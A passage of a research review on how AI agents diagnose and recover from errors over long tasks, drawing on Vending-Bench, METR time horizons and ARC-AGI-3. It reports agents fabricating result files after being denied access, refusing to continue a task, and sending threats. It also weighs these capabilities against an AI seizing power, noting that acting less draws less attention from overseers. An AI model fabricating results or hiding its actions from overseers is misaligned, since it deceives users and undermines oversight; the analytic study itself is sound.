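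These scores probably make models look worse at diagnosis than they are. Pairs of human annotators chose the same step only 40.3% of the time, and 38.1% of the pairs were more than 20 steps apart. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) found that GPT-4o tended to name an early cause where the reference answer was the later step at which the agent gave up. When the researchers told it which of the two they wanted, its accuracy rose to 85% on one set of runs and 31% on another.

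An agent can also repair an error without finding the exact step that caused it. If it discovers that the lodging price is wrong, it can look up the price again without knowing when it misread it. In Rahman and colleagues' software tasks, GPT-5.5 found the exact first mistake in 21.9% of failed runs, but came within three steps of it in 48.7%. Organising the trace better also helps. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4 a graph of how steps had influenced one another, and its accuracy on failures at the fifth step or later rose from 10.8% to 40.5%. The newer Claude Opus 5 gained less because it was already better at reading the raw log.

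### Choosing a repair that fits the cause

On the easier level of ParaRecover, where the error had just occurred, two models scored higher for diagnosing the error than for revising their plans. GPT-5.2 scored 82 out of 100 for diagnosis but 41 for its revised plans, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 79 and 55. The revised plans still led to a finished task 93% of the time for GPT-5.2 and 95% for Opus. The planning scores were low partly because the plans involved unnecessary changes and extra rounds of work, which the scoring penalises.

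The plans also tended to be incomplete. People scored a sample of answers on 13 measures, and the lowest average, 0.24 out of 1, was for whether the new plan repaired related faulty steps as well as the visible failure. In Guan and colleagues' simulation, an agent could often finish the task anyway. Outside a simulation, extra rounds take time and give other people more chances to notice what the agent is doing.

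*Diagnosis Before Recovery* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) identified the usual cause of agents' failures in each of three kinds of task. In the household simulation, agents chose actions that were impossible in the current situation. In tasks involving several apps, they didn't know the right procedure. In financial data extraction, they broke strict formatting rules. The study then compared help aimed at the usual cause with general advice and with help meant for a different problem.

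| Task | No help | Matched help | General help | Mismatched help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks | 40.1% | 91.9% | 52.2% | 52.2% |
| Tasks across several apps | no comparable figure | 70.2% | 61.9% | 64.9% |
| Financial data extraction | 38.0% | 94.5% | 80.5% | 37.8% |

Matched help worked best throughout. Mismatched help performed worst on the financial tasks, where the agent was right less than half as often as with general help, and about as often as with no help. On the app tasks, mismatched help did slightly better than general help, though the difference is within the margin of error. A wrong diagnosis therefore more often made the help useless than left the agent worse off than with no help.

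Some remedies make an agent worse. In the household tasks, part of the matched help was software that ranked the possible actions and showed the agent only the best 12. When the researchers instead showed 12 randomly chosen actions to an agent with general help, its success rate fell from 54.5% to 25.4%, below the 39.6% for an agent with no help on the same tasks. Naming the type of problem without changing anything else left success at 38.8%. So the diagnosis helped only when combined with a remedy that fitted it.

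The diagnosis came from earlier failures on the same kind of task, not from the agents themselves during a run, and the researchers settled the choice of remedies before the final test. On some tasks, the agent also tried a second remedy, but only after an official check had rejected its first result. The high scores in the matched column therefore partly reflect practice, and an agent facing an unfamiliar task would have no such record of failures to use.

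### How the error reaches the agent

A model can respond differently to the same error depending on how the error message reaches it. In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) studied this in 13 openly available models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, using tool failures that call for three different responses. The agent should repeat the call after a dropped connection, correct the call after a message that a field must not be empty, and stop and tell the user after a refusal of permission.

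Agents normally find the error in the tool's output. When it appeared there, five of the first six models tested retried the call after a temporary failure in at most 37% of cases. The researchers then removed the failed call from the conversation and put the same error in a note attached to the user's request, and the same five models almost always responded correctly to temporary and correctable failures. They evidently could choose the right response, much as the models in Tsui's experiments could correct an error once it seemed to be someone else's.

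No arrangement was best for every model. With the failed call removed, Llama-3.1-8B kept calling the tool after being denied permission, and adding "Do not call any tool again" did not stop it in any of 60 trials. It stopped in 59 of 60 trials when that instruction came in a new message after the failed call. The larger Llama-3.3-70B stopped 95% of the time with the original error message, 2% with the failed call removed and 100% with the new message.

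Woo and colleagues added the new message to the software that runs the model, along with a sentence about what to do next. On one benchmark of tool failures, this raised success after explicit errors by 14.2 percentage points for small models and 10.5 for larger ones. Part of that gain comes from telling the models what to do, so it doesn't measure how well they diagnose errors themselves. The software identified the kind of failure well enough to give correct guidance for only 29.8% of the explicit errors. When the kind of failure was always identified correctly, success was another 17 to 19 points higher.

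The new message made no measurable difference to the final result on the 24 longer tasks that Kraishan had used to compare loud and silent failures. Woo and colleagues point out that correcting one step may not change the outcome of the whole task.

In a small test, the new message helped a coding agent know when to give up. A data service refused the agent access, and the agent reported the problem in all 12 runs with the message. Without the message, the agent wrote a file of invented results in two of six runs when based on Qwen3-8B and in three of six when based on Qwen3-32B.

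Advice to retry a failed call is safe to follow when the call only reads data. If a payment call times out, the money may already have been sent, so an agent that follows the advice may pay twice.

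## Do errors fade or build up over a long run?

The formula p(1 − dr) uses the same error rate for every step, but an agent's error rate can change during a run. It falls if the agent gets used to the task and corrects earlier mistakes, and it rises if each uncorrected mistake makes the next one more likely. Over hundreds of steps, this change can matter more than the initial rate.

Agents whose errors build up often loop, repeating the same or nearly the same action without progress. When an action fails and the observation barely changes, the agent faces almost the same choice again and tends to choose the same action. Each repetition also adds another example of that action to the trace.

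Derailment is a lasting departure from the task, and it often starts with a false belief. The agent acts on the belief, gets a result that doesn't fit, and explains the result without revising the belief. From that explanation, it finds something new to do, such as filing a complaint. After enough of these steps, most of the trace is about the complaint rather than the original task.

### Simulated shopkeepers

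In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) observed errors both fading and building up in a simulated vending machine business. The agent started with $500 and paid a $2 daily fee. It had to find suppliers, order stock by email, set prices and send a helper agent to fill the machine. None of these steps was hard, but a run could last 2,000 messages. The agent could see only the most recent 30,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and had tools for keeping notes on the rest.

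Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an average net worth of $2,218 at the end of its five runs. OpenAI's o3-mini came second with $907, and one person who tried the task for five hours reached $844. But even the best models had runs that derailed, and Sonnet sold nothing in its worst run.

The failures usually began when the agent assumed that goods had arrived by the morning of the expected delivery date in a supplier's email, although they could come later that day. It told its helper to fill the machine, and the helper reported an error because the goods weren't there. This clearly showed that something was wrong. The agent could have solved the problem by waiting or checking the stock again later, but it misdiagnosed the cause.

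In Sonnet's worst run, the agent decided the system had broken down. It searched for a support team that did not exist, wrote to imaginary executives, and announced that it was closing the business. When the $2 fee kept coming out of its account, it treated the charges as theft and wrote to the FBI. It then refused to continue because "The business is dead". It still had $476 of its original $500, so every mistake up to that point had been cheap and reversible.

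Other models derailed in different ways. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its stock once, before a delivery came, and concluded that the supplier had cheated it. It sent the supplier daily legal threats, with deadlines that shrank from 30 days to one second. In its worst run, o3-mini began writing that it would use a tool instead of using it, and continued for about 1,300 messages until the run ended.

Recovery was rare but possible. Gemini 2.0 Flash declared its business a failure at message 245. More than 800 messages later, it reread a delivery email and noticed that the email was dated after its failed attempt to fill the machine. It then restocked and made some sales. It could recover this late because an idle business in the simulation lost little more than $2 a day, and there was no rival or investigator to take advantage of the delay.

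Running out of memory does not seem to explain the derailments. Sonnet's sales stopped on day 102 on average, about 51 days after its 30,000-token context window filled. Across nine models, the day the window filled was only weakly related to the day sales stopped (correlation 0.17). When Backlund and Petersson gave GPT-4o mini a larger window, it did worse.

### The newest models in the same business

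Backlund and Petersson's company, Andon Labs, has since made the task longer and harder in *Vending-Bench 2*. A run covers a simulated year and takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, which is unusually long for a test of agents. A conference slide from AI Engineer (2026) puts Vending-Bench 2 at 2,000 turns and the other benchmarks it lists at 175 or fewer. In the simulation, suppliers may overcharge, deliver late or go out of business, and customers may demand refunds.

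The scores below are average bank balances after a year, from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026).

| Model | Approximate average balance |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,500 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,400 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,200 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,500 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,200 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $5,400 |
| Grok 4.3 | $35 |

According to Andon Labs, the top models keep using their tools at a steady rate all year and show no sign of getting worse. The models of early 2025 slowed down or stopped long before the end. The newer agents also have better tools for notes and reminders, and clearer scoring rules, so the improvement may not come entirely from the models. But an agent that still derailed often probably couldn't average $15,000.

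The balance depends on business skill as well as steadiness, so an agent that haggles badly can stay on task all year and still earn little. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, a summary of the benchmark, reports Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 in a year, roughly four times what GPT-6 Astra made.

Claude Fable 5.2 came only twelfth, for a reason that has little to do with either. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that the agent suspected it was in a test. It took a supplier's going out of business for a trap, and it placed only small orders, so it missed the wholesale discount. It also remembered reading the paper about the benchmark, including how the simulation calculates sales. A model that has read about a test is partly prepared for it, so the newest scores are weaker evidence than they seem of how agents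 handle an unfamiliar long task.

### Mistakes that breed mistakes

In a simulated business, the effect of earlier mistakes is hard to separate from everything else that changes during a run. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, isolated this effect with a task that was hard only because it was long. The model received a list of five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. Each turn, it got one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. It had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

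All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. A constant error rate of about 5% per turn would produce that result. But Sinha and colleagues also scored each turn separately, counting it as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even when that total was wrong. Accuracy on this measure also fell as the task went on.

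The decline could come from the growing length of the text or from the mistakes in it. To find out, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Any loss of accuracy when all the earlier answers are right must come from length, and any further loss as the share of wrong answers rises comes from the mistakes.

Accuracy fell both with the length of the run and with wrong answers in the history. Length affected larger models less, and very large ones such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors. But even their accuracy kept falling as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. Sinha and colleagues call this second effect self-conditioning. They suggest that it comes from training models to predict the most likely continuation of a text, since a text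 full of wrong sums is likely to continue with another one.

Thinking removed the effect in this task. Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer were about equally accurate at turn 100 whether their earlier answers were all wrong or all right. One reason may be that their training rewards right answers instead of likely continuations. Another is that they did not refer back to their earlier answers when they reasoned. Deleting the history also helped models that did not think, but asking them to check their work did not fully solve the problem.

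Ignoring the past works well for sums, but an agent running a business needs its history to know which supplier it has paid. Sinha and colleagues also found self-conditioning in more realistic tasks, including household simulations and online shopping. o3-mini, which also reasons before it acts, still derailed in Vending-Bench. Its trouble began with a false belief about a delivery, and an agent can reason at length from a false belief without questioning it.

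Some arithmetic shows how much self-conditioning could matter. Let the chance of an error at each step be p₀ + af, where p₀ is the error rate after a flawless history, f is the share of earlier steps with an uncorrected error, and a is the strength of self-conditioning. If the agent corrects nothing, f settles at

f = p₀ / (1 − a)

With p₀ = 1%, that is 2% when a = 0.5 and 10% when a = 0.9. Now suppose the agent corrects a share c of its errors, and that a corrected error no longer influences it. Then

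f = p₀(1 − c) / (1 − a(1 − c))

With a = 0.9, correcting half the errors reduces f from 10% to 0.9%, because each correction also prevents the errors that would have followed. Correction therefore helps most when errors lead to more errors, provided it comes early. The calculation assumes that a corrected error does no further harm, but this assumption is weak because the original mistake normally stays in the trace.

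### Starting from someone else's mess

Letta's *Introducing Recovery-Bench* (2025) tests how well an agent works when it starts from another agent's mistakes. Letta, a company that builds agents with long-term memory, had GPT-4o mini attempt command-line tasks and kept the failed attempts. Five stronger models then took over, with the files GPT-4o mini had altered and a record of its actions. They completed 11.2% of the tasks on average, compared with 26.3% when models started with a clean system.

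Part of that fall may be because the tasks that GPT-4o mini failed are probably harder than average. But Letta also varied what the new agent inherited. Models did worst with the full record of the failed attempt, better with a summary, and best with only the files. The full record seems to have misled the agents, or at least distracted them, even though it showed what had already failed.

Models' scores from a clean start were a poor guide to how well they recovered from errors. Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest clean-start score, 34.8%, but came third in Recovery-Bench. GPT-5 came first in Recovery-Bench, though its clean-start score was only 20.2%. These models date from 2025, and they were recovering from another agent's errors. An agent might handle its own errors worse, since models in Tsui's experiments were more likely to overlook a mistake that appeared to be their own.

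The result suggests a remedy that doesn't require a better model. The software around the model could drop the record of a failed attempt and let the agent start again from the current state of the files. The agent would lose anything it could have learned from that record, but in Letta's test the benefit would have outweighed the loss. Dropping the record would not repair damaged files, however, and models did worse than usual with damaged files even when they saw nothing of the failed attempt.

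Errors can also accumulate in the work itself without any sign of them in the trace. Microsoft's DELEGATE-52 benchmark measures this by having a model repeatedly make a change to a document and then reverse it. If the model makes no mistakes, the document ends up as it began. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* reports that documents edited by strong models lost 19% to 34% of their content's fidelity over 20 rounds. The measure ignores formatting, so these losses are changes in meaning.

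If each round loses the same proportion, the loss is between 1% and 2% per round, and a user who checked a single round might well see nothing wrong. For Python programs, the average loss over all 20 rounds was below 1%, or less than 0.05% per round. The difference could be due to models' extensive training on Python, or to the fact that a broken program often fails with an error message, while a wrong figure in a ledger gives no visible sign. The benchmark does not separate these explanations.

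DELEGATE-52 is a stress test, with hardly any checking between rounds. Microsoft points out that commercial systems can reduce the losses with verification and specialised tools, and that its own simple set of tools did not eliminate the losses. If the agent kept a copy of the original document, checking against it would catch many of these errors, but many tasks have no original to compare against.

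### How long a task agents can finish

Despite this evidence of decay, the length of tasks that agents can complete has grown rapidly. Kwa, West and colleagues at the research organisation METR timed skilled people on software and research tasks and gave the same tasks to AI agents (*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, 2025). An agent's 50% time horizon is how long skilled people take to do the tasks that the agent completes with a 50% success rate. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and the horizon of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

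Mistakes don't lower an agent's horizon if it still finishes the task, so the horizon reflects its ability to correct itself. Kwa and colleagues attribute the horizon's growth partly to better self-correction. When an action failed, newer models were more likely to try something else, while older ones tended to repeat it, so this simple kind of looping had already declined by 2025.

By 2026, some agents' time horizons were becoming too long for METR's tasks to measure well. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), which reanalyses METR's data, reports that the current suite has 228 tasks and estimates GPT-4's horizon at 4 minutes. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) follows a METR rule that excludes models with a 50% horizon above 16 hours from the trend, presumably because few of the tasks are that long.

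A 16-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person 16 hours, not to how long an agent can work unattended. A program can score every one of these tasks automatically. The original tasks also involved no other agents and put little limit on the resources an agent could use. A seizure of power differs from them in all these respects.

### The half-life model

A 50% chance of success is too low for most purposes. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple way to work out the horizon for other chances. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, measured in human working time. Its chance of completing a task of length t is then

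S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

where h is the agent's half-life, which equals its 50% horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. To find the longest task that the agent completes with probability q, set S(t) = q and solve for t:

t = h × log₂(1/q)

With o3's horizon of 110 minutes as the half-life, the model predicts these horizons:

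| Required chance of success | Share of half-life | Predicted horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 110 minutes |
| 80% | 0.32 | 35 minutes |
| 90% | 0.15 | 17 minutes |
| 99% | 0.0145 | 1.6 minutes |
| 99.9% | 0.0014 | 10 seconds |

Even an agent with a half-life of 16 hours would have a 99% horizon of only 14 minutes. But the 99% horizon doubles whenever the half-life doubles, so it takes about six doublings to reach today's half-life, or between three and four years at the pace Kwa and colleagues measured.

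Ord found that this curve fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve, which has one more adjustable parameter. He argues that if the failure rate is constant, long tasks probably consist of many parts that must all succeed, and agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

Suppose an agent completes a one-hour task half the time. If it can never fix a mistake from the first hour, a two-hour task is like two one-hour tasks in a row, and it succeeds 25% of the time. Now suppose that in the second hour it rescues and completes 30% of the runs that went wrong in the first. That adds 15 percentage points, raising its success rate to 40%. Its chance of success then falls by half over the first hour, from 100% to 50%, but by only a fifth over the second, from 50% to 40%. Recovery from old mistakes therefore makes the hourly failure rate fall as tasks get longer. If old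 mistakes caused new ones, the hourly rate would rise, and the agent would complete fewer than 25% of two-hour tasks.

However, this argument doesn't apply to quick corrections. In the runs that Duan and colleagues studied, a successful repair typically came two or three steps after the error. Fixing errors that quickly lowers an agent's failure rate in every minute and so lengthens its half-life, but the rate can still be constant. A constant rate is evidence only that agents seldom rescue runs that have been going wrong for some time.

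People seem to do better on long tasks than a constant failure rate would predict. In METR's data, they succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. At a constant failure rate, they would have completed about 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20%. They may have been better at fixing earlier mistakes. Ord's other explanation is that the data combine people of different ability.

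### Does the failure rate fall?

Later analyses at first suggested that agents recover more than Ord had thought. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, describes two of them. Both used a more flexible curve,

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ)

where s sets the time scale. The failure rate is constant when κ = 1, falls over time when κ is smaller, and rises when κ is larger. Hamilton found a κ of about 0.37 for people and between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models. Ord then changed his mind and concluded in 2026 that agents' failure rates probably do decline as a task goes on.

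Zhao argues that these curves cannot show this, because tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent never recovers from an error and has a half-life of 15 minutes on half of the tasks and four hours on the other half. It completes 45% of one-hour tasks. With a single constant failure rate, it would complete 20% of two-hour tasks, but it completes 36%. The failure rate seems to fall because nearly all the successes on longer tasks come from the easy half. Ord noted this possibility in a footnote to his original paper.

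Running each task more than once helps to separate the two explanations. If an agent's failure rate on a task is constant, two one-hour runs carry the same total risk of failure as one two-hour run. The agent's chance of succeeding in both runs of a one-hour task should then equal its chance of succeeding in a single run of a two-hour task. This also holds for a mix of easy and hard tasks, as long as the mix is the same at every task length. Likewise, the 50% horizon for succeeding in four runs out of four should be a quarter of the horizon for one run.

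The gap in METR's data is smaller. Zhao cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría in which the horizon for four successes was shorter by a factor of only about 2.3, on average across models. Taken at face value, this means agents become more likely to fail as a task goes on. Zhao's own estimates for five frontier models in an older release of the data suggest the same. In a newer release, the answer depends on how METR obtained the human times.

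This is not yet good evidence that errors build up. The calculation assumes that long tasks differ from short ones only in length, and METR never tested the same task at several lengths. If human working time is only a loose guide to how hard a task is for an AI, the data could look like this without any build-up. Runs can also succeed or fail together because of, for example, a shared technical fault, which pushes the estimate in the same direction. Zhao reduced this problem by comparing runs from different batches.

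Different estimates of the same model's time horizons can suggest either a falling or a rising failure rate. In the 2025 data, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. The ratio, 0.25, is a little below the 0.32 that a constant failure rate predicts, which suggests a falling rate. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) gives METR's estimates from March 2026 as about 55 and 20 minutes, a ratio of 0.36, which suggests a rising rate. Time horizons therefore do not settle whether agents recover from old mistakes.

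### Whether consistency has kept pace

Repeated runs can also show how far an agent's success depends on luck. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models five times on each of 165 general assistant tasks (from a benchmark called GAIA) and 26 airline customer service tasks (from one called τ-bench). The models came out between early 2024 and mid-2026, and the newest included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. If an agent succeeds in a share p of its attempts at a task, its consistency on that task is

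(2p − 1)²

This equals 1 if all five attempts succeed or all five fail. Four successes out of five give 0.36, and three give 0.04.

Consistency was low for every model, and the agents often failed at tasks they had shown they could do. Overall reliability rose only slightly over the two years, although accuracy improved a lot. The reliability score also covers robustness to disruption and how well agents judge their own success. Reliability gains were moderate in customer service and almost absent in the general tasks.

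An agent that lacks an ability needed for a task should fail the task every time. If it succeeds in three attempts out of five, it has the ability, and something went wrong during the other two runs. Good self-correction would recover many of those failed runs, so inconsistent results suggest that agents still do too little of it.

But the consistency score can fall as a model improves. If a model used to fail a task every time and now succeeds four times out of five, its consistency on that task drops from 1 to 0.36. Some of the apparent lack of progress may therefore come from models that are partway to mastering harder tasks. Rabanser and colleagues also found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model can approach a task in more ways and does not always use the same one.

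Most models coped well when Rabanser and colleagues made some of the tools fail, which fits other evidence that agents handle obvious faults. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning hurt many models more. The agents took similar kinds of actions from run to run, but in different orders.

Recent models have become better at estimating how often they succeed. When they report 80% confidence, they are now right closer to 80% of the time. On the general tasks, however, they have not become noticeably better at telling which of their attempts succeeded, and some of the newest models are worse at it. Such an agent may correctly estimate that one run in five fails without being able to tell whether the current run is one of them.

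## Can an agent learn an unfamiliar setting within a single run?

An agent that corrects a slip returns to a plan that was basically sound. If it types an airport code into the wrong box, for example, it still knows what the booking form is for. In an unfamiliar setting, an agent may not know what its actions do or even what counts as success, so it has no sound plan to return to. It must first work out the rules, and many of its early mistakes will be reasonable given what it knows.

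If an agent can learn a new setting from a few observations, it needs little practice there. In March 2026, results on the best-known test of this ability suggested that AI models had almost none. By November, the best models had nearly perfect scores on it.

### How an agent learns with fixed weights

A model whose weights are fixed can learn during a run only from its context, the text it can currently read. Suppose an agent uses a program whose "Save" button deletes the file. At first, the agent will guess that the button saves the file. After it presses the button once, its context includes both the press and the missing file, so it is unlikely to press the button again even though its weights haven't changed.

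In a long run, the trace outgrows the context window, the largest amount of text the model can read at once. The agent then acts on a shortened memory m instead of the whole trace:

aₜ₊₁ ~ π( · | g, mₜ)

mₜ₊₁ = f(mₜ, aₜ₊₁, oₜ₊₁)

Here, o is the newest observation and f is the rule for updating the memory. The rule might cut off the oldest text (truncation), replace it with a summary (compaction), or keep only notes the agent chose to write.

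Each rule loses different information. Truncation removes the early steps, when an agent in a new setting makes many of its discoveries. A summary tends to keep conclusions and drop the evidence for them. For example, an agent might conclude that "Save" deletes files when it deletes only files that came from an email. If the summary keeps only that conclusion, the agent can't discover its mistake by rereading it. Notes record what the agent thought was important when it wrote them, which may have been before it understood the setting.

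Software can avoid some of this loss by storing the full trace outside the context. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) describes a prize-winning system by Alexis Fox and colleagues that lets a model search a complete history of what it saw and did. But when the run ends, everything in the context disappears unless the software saves it, and the next run starts from the same weights. This limitation is behind Patel's complaint that models don't learn on the job.

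In principle, an agent can learn how an unfamiliar setting works from very few actions. If each action has two possible outcomes, k actions can distinguish at most 2ᵏ possible sets of rules. An agent could therefore identify the right one of 1,000 equally likely sets in about 10 well-chosen actions, whereas testing them one at a time would take about 500 on average. This works only if the true rules are among those the agent considers.

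### Training an agent to adapt

Researchers were deliberately training agents to learn this way years before language models became agents. *RL²* (2016), by Yan Duan, John Schulman and colleagues, used a neural network with an internal memory that it updated at every step. Training repeated four steps:

1. The program drew a task at random, such as finding a target in a new maze.
2. The agent attempted that task several times and kept its memory between attempts. At each step it received its latest observation, its previous action and the reward.
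3. The training algorithm adjusted the weights to increase the total reward over all the attempts.
4. The program wiped the memory and drew another task.

Training maximised the expected total reward, R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ, over randomly drawn tasks, where Rᵢ is the reward in attempt i. Because later attempts also counted, the agent gained by spending part of the first attempt finding out how the task worked.

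The researchers then froze the weights and gave the agent new tasks. In a new maze, it usually reached the target faster on the second attempt because it remembered some of the first, although it sometimes failed to use what it had found. It also did about as well as specially designed algorithms on many problems of finding the best-paying of several slot machines.

DeepMind's *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) applied the same idea on a much larger scale. Its agent, AdA, acted in a simulated three-dimensional world where a program generated the layout, the goal and the rules for what happened when objects touched. Some of these rules were hidden. During training, an automatic curriculum chose tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard. AdA could then solve new tasks within a few attempts, with its weights frozen, and it adapted about as quickly as people did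 on a set of hand-designed tasks. AdA adapted better with larger models, longer memories and more varied training tasks.

Both agents had practised adapting on a vast number of tasks, though not on the new ones. This supports the view that correction can replace practice, because an AI might learn to adapt on harmless problems and then need little experience with a dangerous one. But the new tasks came from the same simulated worlds as the old ones or closely resembled them. Both agents could also attempt a new task several times, with a reset after each attempt.

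### Games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) tests whether an agent can learn settings that its developers did not choose. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, set up a small game studio and made 135 original puzzle games. Each shows a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player can use at most five keys, an undo button and clicks on cells. The player must discover what these controls do and how to win. Nothing changes until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. Later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

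Only 25 of the games are public. The foundation uses 55 others to test commercial models and keeps the last 55 for a competition. It made the private games harder and deliberately different from the public ones, so that developers would gain less by preparing for the games they could see.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept it only if at least two of them completed it at first sight. An agent's score for a completed level is

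(h / a)²

where a is the number of actions the agent took and h is roughly the median for people who completed the level. An agent that takes twice as many actions scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many would score 1%. The formula gives only a little extra credit for beating people. Levels the agent doesn't complete score zero, and later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth one fifteenth of the score and the last a third.

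Only actions in the game count, so an agent can think as long as it likes between moves. The score therefore measures how much experience an agent needs, which is the quantity at issue in the debate about practice. Players may restart a level, but *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) explains that the restart and all the earlier moves still count; practising a level this way therefore worsens an agent's score.

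When the benchmark launched, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.5%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.4%, GPT-5.4 0.2% and Grok 4.20 0.1%. An agent that completed only the first level of every five-level game at a human pace would have scored 6.7%.

### How the early models failed

The next models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, did no better, scoring 0.43% and 0.18%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 of their replays to find out why.

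Most often, a model learned what an action did but not how to use it. In one game, the player had to turn a container and dip it in paint to copy a target picture. Opus identified the key that turned the container by its fourth step and the key that dipped it by its sixth, but it never combined the two facts into a plan.

The models also mistook new games for old ones. GPT-5.5 treated a game about matching keys as Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle, and wasted moves testing rules that did not apply. In another game, it correctly noticed that objects moved as mirror images, but then considered Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi. Opus, by contrast, tended to settle on one theory quickly and act on it confidently, even when the theory was wrong.

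The most worrying case for self-correction is a level that Opus won for the wrong reason. It completed the first level of one game in 37 actions while believing that a click teleported its character, and the level happened to be forgiving enough for this to work. The second level required pushing objects and matching shapes, and Opus never recovered from its false theory. Failing the first level would have given it at least some reason to look for a mistake, but winning appeared to confirm the theory.

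One result suggests that difficulty seeing the grids made the early models look worse at learning than they were, though it is unclear by how much. *DiG-bench* (2026) rewrote the logic of five public games as short strings of text, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.4% on the official test, needed an average of 29 steps per level, compared with 47 for people. The text versions could not reproduce everything, since some of the puzzles are inherently spatial, and the private games are harder than the public ones.

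*ARC-AGI-3* argues that perception was not what limited the models. Its evidence is that hand-built instructions and tools raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game without changing the grids. The same setup left the model at 0% on another game. The two findings are compatible if a model can read the grids but reading them takes so much effort that it reasons badly about the rules. The researchers who built the tools had studied some of the public games in advance, so the 97.1% came from a system that had practised as a whole, even if the model had not.

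### Scores with and without a better memory

Part of the problem turned out to be the software around the models. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in July. According to The Decoder, the official setup discarded the model's reasoning after each action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a setup that kept the reasoning between steps and summarised old context instead of cutting it off. With these two settings, Sol solved all six levels of the game with the paint container, where no leading model had got past the first level in the official setup.

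ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* defines the two setups the foundation now uses. With the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it selects. With the Provider Adapter, the developer's own software preserves the model's reasoning and compacts long conversations. The Standard score is the closest available measure of the model's performance on its own.

| Model | Date (2026) | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
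|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

All these scores are for private games. The Opus 5 score comes from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), and the newest ones come from Faisal and from ARC Prize's results table. In the table, better models account for the rise from 0.5% to 81.2% with the Standard harness, and better memory accounts for most of what remained.

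An agent could get a Standard score of 62.7% in different ways. It could complete every level with about 26% more actions than people take, since 1/√0.627 is 1.26, or it could match people on some levels and fail others worth 37.3% of the total. If failure were permanent, only the first would be a modest shortfall.

The adapter seems to help mainly by preserving what the agent has already learned. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter and reasoning effort set to none, 34 points higher than it scored with maximum effort in the Standard harness. At that setting, there is presumably little private reasoning to preserve, so much of the benefit may come from the record of earlier moves and results.

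In Letta's tests, agents did worse when given the full record of an earlier attempt, but that record came from a weaker agent that had failed. An agent's record of its own experiments is probably more useful, and newer models may also be better at ignoring the misleading parts.

More thinking also let Astra finish in fewer actions, which lowered the cost of the Standard test from $48,090 at medium effort to $26,098 at maximum effort, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. Thinking more in order to act less is valuable for an AI that wants to avoid attention, since other people can see its actions but may not see its thoughts.

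### Rehearsing in a model of the game

An agent that has worked out the rules can use them to test plans before acting. ARC Prize found that Astra turned each game into a compact set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track the game's state. *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026) quotes an example in which Astra noted the current level, the direction a hub was facing and the length of each moving part.

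*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Schema, a system in which a model writes a program that imitates the game it is playing. Schema checks the program's predictions against everything that has happened so far, and the model revises the program when a prediction is wrong. The agent then uses the program to search for a plan before acting in the real game.

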